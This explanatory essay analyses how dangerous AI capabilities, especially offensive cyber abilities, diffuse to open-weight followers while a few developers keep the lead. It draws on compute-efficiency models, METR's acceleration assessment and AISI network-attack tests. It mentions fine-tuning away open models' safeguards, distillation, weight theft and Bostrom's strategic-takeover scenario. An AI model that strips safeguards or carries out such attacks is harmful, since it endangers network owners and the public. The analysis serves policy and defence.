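# When dangerous AI capabilities spread but a few developers keep the lead: consequences for strategy

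## What spreads, what stays concentrated, and why it matters for strategy

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. In late 2026 only a few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build frontier models. Other developers reach the same abilities some months later, and some of them publish their models for anyone to download. People who plan for the dangers of advanced AI have to account for both the leading companies and the developers who catch up. Much of the strategic thinking they inherited considered only the leaders. It assumed that a handful of projects would determine the outcome, so whoever could influence those projects could make the world safe.

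### Weights, compute and copying

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly. Anyone who has the finished file and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the file on machines it controls, and customers send in requests and get answers back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users of open-weight models can run them privately, adapt them to their own work, pay only for computing time, and rely on them not to change or disappear when a provider changes its plans.

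A developer that runs every copy of a model can watch for misuse, ban users, fix a safeguard after someone gets around it, or withdraw the model. In June 2026, Anthropic shut off everyone's access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after the US Commerce Department put export controls on them, as Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain*. A developer can't withdraw a model that has been copied to thousands of private computers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an international scientific report as saying that, after publication, there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback" of the copies.

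Safeguards are also easy to remove once a model's weights are published. Users can undo the training that taught a model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples. They can also delete code that blocks harmful uses, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that users have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Developers therefore have to address dangerous abilities before release, for example by leaving the relevant material out of the training data, the method that O'Brien and colleagues tested.

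Training, which sets a model's weights, is the expensive part. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For a run of 10^26 operations, a single chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years, and ten thousand such chips working without a pause would need nearly four months. Few organisations can afford hardware on that scale, which is a large part of why so few build frontier models. Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* describes how the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls over time as chips and algorithms improve. Someone who downloads weights that another developer has already trained pays only to run the model.

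Followers can also catch up faster through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower sends the stronger model many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It doesn't need the stronger model's weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of doing this through thousands of accounts and millions of exchanges with its Claude models, Axios reported. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic argued that distillation takes far less compute than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but cannot by itself let them match or pass it. Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it sells the models in question. But the limit it describes fits how distillation works, since a follower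 can only copy a model that already exists. A developer that combined distillation with strong research of its own might do better.

### The few-projects assumption

The few-projects assumption is the premise that only a handful of AI projects matter for safety, so influencing them is enough. Its best-known source is *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom asked whether one project could get so far ahead of the rest that it gained a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Such a project might form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

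The answer depended on how far ahead the leader was and how fast what Bostrom called the takeoff would be, meaning the passage from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. According to Katja Grace's summary of the argument in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the leader in past technology races was typically a few months to a few years ahead. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, a lead of months is more than enough. Bostrom thought that even a slower takeoff could favour the leader heavily. Suppose the takeoff lasts a year, the system takes over most of the work of improving itself after nine months, and one project starts six months before the next. When the leader finishes, the follower is only halfway through and still three months from the point where its own system takes over.

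It followed that a government could track the leading project by watching the few with the most resources. It also followed that close competition was dangerous, because each project would have a reason to skimp on safety to move faster, and Bostrom expected this to get worse as the number of competitors rose. In a later paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom applied the same reasoning to openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities. Such openness could tighten the race around the arrival of advanced AI until a project could no longer win while using any safety method that slowed it down or reduced performance. More recent writing often keeps this focus on leading projects but debates how many there should be. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, from the research organisation Forethought, asks whether the West should have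 one project or several to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). It leans against a single project, with much uncertainty, because a single project would concentrate power.

Bostrom accepted the premise with reservations. In his book, he allowed that a small team, or even a lone programmer, might take the final step if most of the groundwork is public, and he pointed out that stopping all such work would take much more surveillance than tracking the front-runner.

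Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, went further in a guest contribution to Grace's post. He argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group with a lead still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and normally gains more by selling a technology than by hoarding it. To outcompete everyone else, a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive. A thousandfold gain would make it equal to a trillion-dollar effort, which he estimated was still smaller than the world's militaries. He considered a jump of the necessary size conceivable but unlikely.

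Twelve years later, AI has spread much as Christiano expected, but the leaders are still in front. This is consistent with Christiano's argument, which was about whether a small group could outgrow the world. A group can fail to do that and still stay some months ahead of its nearest imitator.

### Three claims in one

Put plainly, the few-projects assumption contains three separate claims:

- Few developers can build the strongest system.
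- Few actors possess dangerous capabilities.
- Few parties need to agree for the world to be safe.

In a fast takeoff, there is little need to distinguish between who leads and who has dangerous capabilities. The project with the strongest system is the only one with capabilities that matter, and it settles the outcome before any other project catches up, so an agreement has to bind only the projects competing for the lead. The distinction matters more when progress is slower. If a capability becomes dangerous at some fixed level of performance, a leader crosses that level first and followers cross it later, one after another. Only a few developers can build the strongest system at any moment, while the number of actors with the dangerous capability keeps growing.

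In the split picture, dangerous capabilities reach many actors while a few developers still build the strongest models. The claim about building is then true, the claim about possession is false, and the claim about agreement is in doubt.

The case for an agreement among a few leading developers is in doubt but not refuted. If the most severe risks come from the most capable models, overseeing the largest developers can address those risks, "at least for a time", as Heim and Pilz put it. Followers who rely on distillation might also slow down if the models they copy stopped improving. But an agreement among the leaders doesn't affect weights already published, and a developer outside the agreement can go on training. How much an agreement could achieve depends on the specific danger and on how independent the followers are.

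The claim about building is also open to doubt. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers may well have very good models that they keep private. Public tests cannot rule this out. If Stamos is right, there are still few leaders, but outsiders may be wrong about who they are. Sakana AI of Tokyo claims that its Fugu Ultra system, which switches between publicly available models, performs at the level of Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model. If so, a company could reach frontier performance without training a frontier model, although it would depend on other developers continuing to supply the underlying models.

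### Holding a capability and leading

An actor holds a capability if it can use it, and leads if it is more capable than everyone else. The distinction matters because some dangers depend on how capable an actor is, and others on how far ahead it is.

A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's network needs a model good enough to get past its defences. A better model elsewhere does not help the hospital unless someone has already used it to repair the network. A trading firm's model, by contrast, earns money only so far as it beats its rivals' models. Heim and Pilz class trading with chess as a contest in which a small relative advantage can bring a disproportionate reward. Military competition between states is much the same. Grace made the related point that if copies of an extremely capable AI serve many different owners, no owner gains a strategic advantage. Even so widely held,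 a capability can still do a great deal of harm.

Anthropic's statement of July 2026 distinguishes the two kinds of danger. Its primary concern is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States and use them for permanent military superiority or repression. Whether a model's weights are published is irrelevant to that danger, and the worst such model might be one that a state trained in secret. The secondary concern is misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks. Publication matters for misuse because a developer can hardly monitor open weights and can never withdraw them. The company wants chip controls and action against distillation mainly to protect the lead, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to address misuse.

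In 2026, advanced cyberattack capabilities spread to more holders while the frontier kept moving. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Anthropic considered the model too powerful for general release (Shah, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, 2026). In November, the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI then tested it on three new simulated networks with stronger security and found that it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Moonshot had announced beforehand that it had reduced the model's capacity for cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). Even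 with this reduction, the model evidently matched the closed frontier of five months earlier.

By then the frontier had moved. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete AISI's hardest range (its term for these simulated networks), a hardened network called Zero Energy with no deliberately planted way in. AISI had reported on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that both OpenAI models could. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer of the two, succeeded in all 12 runs at a median cost of $168, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The test was easier than attacking a real company would be, because there were no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The OpenAI models also ran with their safeguards off. OpenAI's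 ordinary customers do not get that version, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards.

### The policies at stake

Policies against the dangers of AI depend on the three claims to different degrees. Pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier capabilities without stopping them, relies most directly on the idea that few parties need to agree, because the leading labs could arrange it among themselves. Treaties between states would involve governments that can bind their own companies, but they would also have to deal with projects too small or too well hidden for inspectors to find. Rules triggered by training compute apply to a developer once a training run passes a set number of operations. They assume that larger runs are more dangerous, but a follower may reach the same ability with a smaller run.

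Export controls on chips and measures against distillation mainly preserve a lead, though they may also delay the spread of what the leaders have already achieved. Limits on access, such as Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, keep a dangerous model from most people until an open-weight model catches up. Defenders prepare on the assumption that open models will catch up. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to find and repair weaknesses before the same capabilities become available without safeguards.

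## How capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

A dangerous capability can spread to more actors while the same few developers keep their lead, because the technical progress that makes old capabilities cheaper also makes new ones possible. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain this with a short mathematical argument in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*.

A developer spends i dollars on training compute. Hardware converts the money into a number of operations, b = f_h(i), and algorithms convert the operations into performance, p = f_a(b). Together:

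p = f_a(f_h(i))

Pilz and colleagues use the term "compute efficiency" for the combined conversion and write it as f_c, so that p = f_c(i). They use "performance" to mean a direct measurement, such as how accurately a language model predicts the next word. A capability is something the model can do in practice, such as finding a security flaw. They assume that a model acquires a capability once its performance passes a certain level.

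Both conversions improve over time. The chips used for machine learning doubled in operations per dollar about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that better algorithms cut the operations needed to match AlexNet, an influential 2012 image classifier, by a factor of 44 in seven years. The two gains multiply. According to figures that Pilz and colleagues cite, training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

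### The access effect and the performance effect

Suppose compute efficiency improves between one year and the next. Then any given sum buys better performance than it did before:

f_c(i) next year > f_c(i) this year, for every i

A developer that spends the same amount every year therefore gets steadily better models. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect.

The access effect follows from the same inequality. If reaching a given level of performance costs $1 billion this year, the same amount will buy a higher level next year. Because performance rises with spending, a smaller sum will then be enough to reach the original level, and developers who could not afford the capability before may be able to afford it.

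Pilz and colleagues apply this to three groups: large compute investors, who spend heavily to advance the frontier; secondary actors, who have moderate budgets; and individuals and small research groups, who have very little to spend. As efficiency improves, the large investors reach each new capability first. The secondary actors reach it later and the individuals last, by which time the large investors have far better models. Capabilities can therefore spread while the leaders stay ahead, even without copying or secrecy.

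### A worked example

How long the followers wait depends on how fast efficiency grows. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated this for language models. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks (standard tests), and related each model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability a given proportional increase in compute adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k at 0.168 and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. Through the performance effect, a developer that never increased its compute would still gain about 0.3 units of capability a year, a little over half of the 0.55 units the frontier was gaining.

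Suppose that a capability costs $1 billion to train today and that the cost falls sixfold a year. After t years it costs $1 billion divided by 6^t. A developer with $100 million can afford it when 6^t = 10, which gives t = log 10 / log 6, or about 1.3 years. A developer with $10 million has to wait about 2.6 years, until 6^t = 100. Each further tenfold cut in budget adds 1.3 years.

By the same arithmetic, a lead of a few months is small. Efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.4 (the square root of six) in six months, so a developer that uses the leader's methods with two-fifths of the leader's budget would be six months behind.

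The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate k from only three families of Meta's Llama models, and the results ranged from no yearly fall to a fiftyfold one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an older estimate of about threefold a year. It also says that hardware performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.3 a year. That gain is additional, because Ho and colleagues measured only algorithms.

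| Yearly fall in training cost | Wait with $100 million | Wait with $10 million | Efficiency growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (older estimate, algorithms only) | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 1.7 times |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues, algorithms only) | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 2.4 times |
| 7.8-fold (the same with cheaper hardware) | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | 2.8 times |
| 50-fold (top of the range) | 0.6 years | 1.2 years | 7.1 times |

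The example counts the final training run but leaves out failed runs, experiments, salaries and the cost of using the model afterwards. It assumes followers have the data and engineering skill a large run requires, and that they learn of every new method as soon as the leaders do. It also applies the same rate of improvement to small and large runs, as Ho and colleagues did because they lacked data.

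It also holds budgets constant, but the leaders' compute has grown. By Ho and colleagues' figures, the frontier advances about 0.275 units in six months, which corresponds to roughly a fivefold difference in effective compute (operations adjusted for the quality of the algorithms). A follower that reaches a capability six months after the leader may need only two-fifths of the operations the leader used, but by then the leader's newest model has about five times the follower's effective compute.

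### Training, downloading, distilling and stealing

The calculation covers followers who train their own models from scratch. They do not depend on anyone else's model and could in principle overtake the leader. But they bear the full cost and have to learn the methods from published papers, leaks, or staff who change employers, or rediscover them.

Once one developer publishes its weights, everyone else can skip the training. In the example, the $10 million developer would wait 2.6 years for the capability, but gets it after 1.3 years if a $100 million developer trains it by then and publishes the weights. Individuals with no training budget get it on the same day. The public's wait therefore depends on the fastest developer willing to publish, and hardly on the budgets of slower developers.

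Distillation makes training cheaper for anyone who can query a stronger model. Pilz and colleagues did not include it in their analysis, and Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate because the compute behind the stronger model would distort the relation between a model's own training compute and its capability. The rate of sixfold a year may therefore understate how quickly a follower can catch up by distilling. If, for illustration, distillation cut the cost of matching a model to a fifth, the $100 million developer would wait less than five months instead of 1.3 years.

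A thief who copies the weights also avoids the cost of training, and can take a model that its developer has never released. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that a rival state wanting to move from fast follower to the frontier would have to steal such a model while it is new. Developers' security record gives some reason for concern. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and stole information about how its researchers design models, but not model weights. The think tank RAND grades AI developers' security on five levels, the highest of which should withstand the world's most capable attackers. In 2025 Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with the second-lowest level. A state that stole a model might well keep it secret, in which case there would be one more strong competitor but the public would not gain access to the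 model.

Pilz and colleagues call the time between the first discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors the critical period. Society can use this period to write rules, repair weaknesses and build defences. Pilz and colleagues want developers to test for dangerous capabilities and share what they learn with governments, because society cannot prepare until someone notices the capability. Publishing the weights of the first model to have the capability would reduce the critical period to almost nothing. Ordinary efficiency gains end the period more slowly, but a developer cannot prevent them by guarding its own model.

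### What would let the followers catch up

At constant budgets, the leader in the example stays 1.3 years ahead of the $100 million developer indefinitely. This would change if performance reached a ceiling, beyond which improvement is impossible or useless. For example, classifiers have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, which leaves little to gain. Once the leaders reach such a ceiling, further efficiency gains hardly help them, but the cost of reaching it keeps falling for everyone else, so the followers catch up one after another.

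Ceilings of this kind apply to particular tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra already completes AISI's hardest simulated network in every run, so on that test a follower can match the leader, and the leader can improve only in cost or speed. Real networks don't have the same fixed ceiling, because their defenders can keep repairing them. A general ceiling on AI capability would end the split, but there is little sign of one. Pilz and colleagues cite research that found a hard technical limit only in a simplified experiment. They add that rapidly diminishing returns could have much the same effect as a ceiling.

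Even if AI capabilities reached a ceiling, a company might keep its customers because its AI is built into products they already use, or because its size lets it charge less. That would preserve its market position but not its lead in capability.

Pilz and colleagues note that the gap could also narrow if frontier developers chose to put safety ahead of capability. In the example, the $100 million developer would catch up within 1.3 years if the leader stopped improving, provided that efficiency kept growing without the leader's research.

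### What would let the leaders pull away

The simplest way for a leader to extend its lead is to spend more. Investment by AI companies grew thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and most of the growth in training budgets came from the largest developers. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million by 2023. If the leader in the example doubles its budget every two years while the follower's stays at $100 million, then after four years the leader spends forty times as much, and the lag has grown from 1.3 years to about 2.1. If both budgets double every two years, the lag instead shrinks to about 1.1 years, because the follower's budget keeps growing while it waits. Pilz and colleagues expect that leaders can sustain exponential spending growth only for a limited time.

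Secret methods have a similar effect. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in some detail in 2019 but published almost no such information about GPT-4 in 2023. At sixfold yearly growth, a secret technique that halves the compute needed for a given result adds a little under five months to a developer's lead, until someone else finds it. Several of the largest companies also design their own chips, which can give their internal teams cheaper or earlier access to good hardware.

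Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors, could matter more than either of these. A leader whose models speed up its research finds new methods sooner and uses them to train better models, which may speed up its research again. If it also keeps the methods and models to itself, followers would not benefit from either until they had comparable systems of their own.

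### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on this comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

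METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues. Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

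The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

AI's share of the acceleration is harder to determine. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and thinks that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of protecting confidential details that might help competitors move faster. This explanation serves Anthropic's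 interests, but it is also consistent with secret methods being part of the company's lead.

The index should be read with some caution. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data, it usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of cases in which nothing had changed. METR's conclusion is considerably safer than a single alarm because it draws on a full year of data and much other evidence. Still, AI research can speed up for other reasons. Ho and colleagues found that frontier progress had already become almost twice as fast from April 2024. They thought progress over the following year probably beat the earlier trend because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the original index, found acceleration mainly in programming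 and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

If METR's assessment is right, AI must be making Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

AI progress comes from better methods and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, all the acceleration has to come from methods. Ho and colleagues estimate that methods supply about 54% of ordinary progress, so methods would have to improve about 2.9 times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that range, or four to nine times. Because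 researchers use up the easy ideas first, Cotra puts the labour speed-up now required at perhaps ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

More direct evidence is weaker. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), also of METR, inferred from the same figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, but others at METR disagree.

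### What faster research would do to the gap

Suppose a follower is six months behind and both developers have been advancing at the same pace. The leader then doubles its pace while the follower's stays the same. After one year, the follower would need a year and a half at its own pace to match the leader's newest model, and after two years it would need two and a half. A modest acceleration by only one developer would soon add more to the gap than the original lead did.

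In practice the follower would probably speed up too, because the ability to do AI research can spread by the same routes as other capabilities. Once an open-weight model can do the work that the leader's internal model did some months earlier, followers can use it in their own research. They would still need enough compute to run many copies and test the results, which favours the larger companies. METR's figures concern one leader and don't measure how much of the acceleration others share.

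The lead could grow much faster if the acceleration compounded. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the assessment similarly but notes that the estimates could be wrong or that research could run into bottlenecks. If the acceleration did compound, a lead of a few months might again decide the outcome, as in Bostrom's fast takeoff, and the few-projects assumption would be much more accurate.

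Cotra's own argument includes a serious reason to doubt that progress will keep accelerating. If ideas keep getting harder to find, AI has to give researchers a larger and larger boost just to maintain the new pace. Progress accelerates further only if better models add research capacity faster than the problems get harder. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how strong that finding is.

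### Models that nobody outside has seen

Leading companies use their newest models internally before they sell them. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months in internal testing and refinement. It also reported that an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad would stay unreleased for months. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them. The better a model is at AI research, the more reason a company has to hold it back, because selling access to it would help competitors do the same research.

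This affects both sides of the comparison between leaders and followers. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump, with Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included. METR saw data on some of these internal models but did not have unrestricted access to them. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

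Comparisons based on release dates can understate the diffusion gap. If a capability appears in an internal model three months before release, and an open-weight model matches it five months after release, the gap is eight months rather than five. Followers may also have unreleased models, so the gap between the best private systems could be smaller or larger than the gap between public ones. The months before release are part of the critical period for defenders, who can use that time only if the developer tells them what its model can do.

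## How far behind the leaders open models are

Evaluators usually express the diffusion gap in months. They take an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that did at least as well on the same tests, and count the time between the two release dates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) gives the calculation as a formula:

gap = D − T

D is the open model's release date, and T is the first date on which any closed model had an equal or higher score. For example, the Beijing company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. It scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had already reached that level, and the gap between T and D was 3.4 months.

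Anthropic's Fable 5 had already scored 60 by then. The formula cannot predict when an open model will reach 60, because it applies only to the level open models have already reached. If the leaders have just made an unusually large jump, open models may take longer to catch up than the last gap suggests.

### Cyber tests in July 2026

AISI based its July estimate on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two candidates for the most capable open-weight model on cyberattacks. Each model tried 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, from 18 that needed only a general technical background to eight that normally call for ten or more years of experience. The models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments that a model reads or writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as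 the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

AISI also ran both models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small corporate network that Mythos Preview had been the first to complete. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

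AISI's range of 4 to 7 months combines results from two kinds of test, so it is not a margin of error. The 4-month figure comes from the short tasks and the 7-month figure from simulated networks. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. A model that stalls halfway through a network may also be failing at planning over many steps rather than at hacking. The earlier gap of 6 to 10 months comes from internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, which outsiders cannot check.

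AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar result with different tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates task difficulty and model ability together, so that models can be compared on one scale even if they took different tests. The assessment placed GLM-5.2's cyber ability on par with that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

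Later in July the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it well below the leading American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. The institutes also used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards turning each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the top American models averaged 76%. The institutes did not name those American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The American models gained full control of the target, meaning they could run any code on it, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did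 not do so for any.

The institutes did not convert these results into a gap in months, which would depend on what counts as matching the closed models. If one success is enough, the gap was about three months, because Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones about three months after Mythos Preview first did. But Kimi K3 completed the network in only one of ten attempts, while the most capable closed models did so in six or seven.

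By October, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that its score matched that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the hardest network

In December AISI reported that the gap had "broadly held". Its evidence was the comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results for each of the three networks:

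| Network | Where the attack starts | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: small company with antivirus software on every machine | Inside the network | 3 of 10 attempts, average step 20 of 23 | 2 of 10 attempts, average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced: patched machines, accounts with fewer privileges | Outside, with one vulnerable website | 1 of 10 attempts | 0 of 10 attempts, best run reached step 21 of 23 |
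| Zero Energy: hardened, no planted way in | Network with no known weakness | 0 of 12 attempts | 0 of 12 attempts |

Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5. The two models' results are close, but the samples are small. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with true success rates from about 7% to 65%, so one model could be considerably better than the other without the test showing it.

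The difference from OpenAI's newest models on Zero Energy is much too large to be due to chance. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped the 12th, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). A model that succeeded one time in five would fail 12 times in a row only about 7% of the time. But the setup error in the OpenAI runs complicates the comparison, because Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 had a harder task if they ran without the extra access.

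The December comparison also leaves out the skill of writing working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw), which AISI's three networks did not test separately. This is an important omission because the reduction Moonshot had announced was in this skill, as Maier reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro may therefore be further behind in writing exploits than in attacking networks, at least until someone trains the ability back into the published weights.

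### A steady gap with a rising level

If open models always trail by the same number of months, they improve as fast as the leaders do. Let L_closed(t) be the best closed model's ability at time t, and let g be a constant gap. Then:

L_open(t) = L_closed(t − g)

Open models follow the leaders' curve, but later. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* indicates how steep that curve is. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete, measured by how long people need for them, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

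Suppose closed models can do four-hour tasks and open models, which are 4.7 months behind, can do two-hour tasks. If task length keeps doubling every 4.7 months, then a year later closed models can do tasks of nearly 24 hours and open models tasks of nearly 12. The gap is still 4.7 months, but anyone who downloads an open model can carry out attacks with a far more capable model than a year before. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, were above this trend.

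Open models can fall further behind in ability while the gap in months shrinks. If the length of tasks that leading models can do doubles every eight months, a model eight months behind can do tasks half as long as the leader's. If it doubles every 4.7 months, a model only 5.5 months behind can do tasks less than half as long. AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months to 4.7 between November 2025 and February 2026, although the two estimates cover overlapping periods. The fall in the cyber gap from 6–10 months to 4–7 is therefore weak evidence that open models have come closer to the leaders in ability. But it still gives defenders less time before any given capability becomes public.

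Open models show the same rise. In July the best open model could occasionally break into a weakly defended network. By November another could sometimes break into a network that followed basic security guidance. By then GLM-5.3 had also turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, according to Lee (2026), *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*. Faisal reports that AISI expects open models to catch up during 2027 with the best closed models of December 2026.

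### General ability

In the most recent estimate of general ability, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on 3 December and found another open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, 177 days behind.

Epoch AI found that open models trailed the leaders by an average of four months, or eight points on its Capabilities Index, between January and May 2026. In October 2025 it had put the gap at three months and seven points. The gap may have widened a little, but one month is a small difference for this kind of measurement. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a range of four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

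| Source and date | Tests | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, June 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
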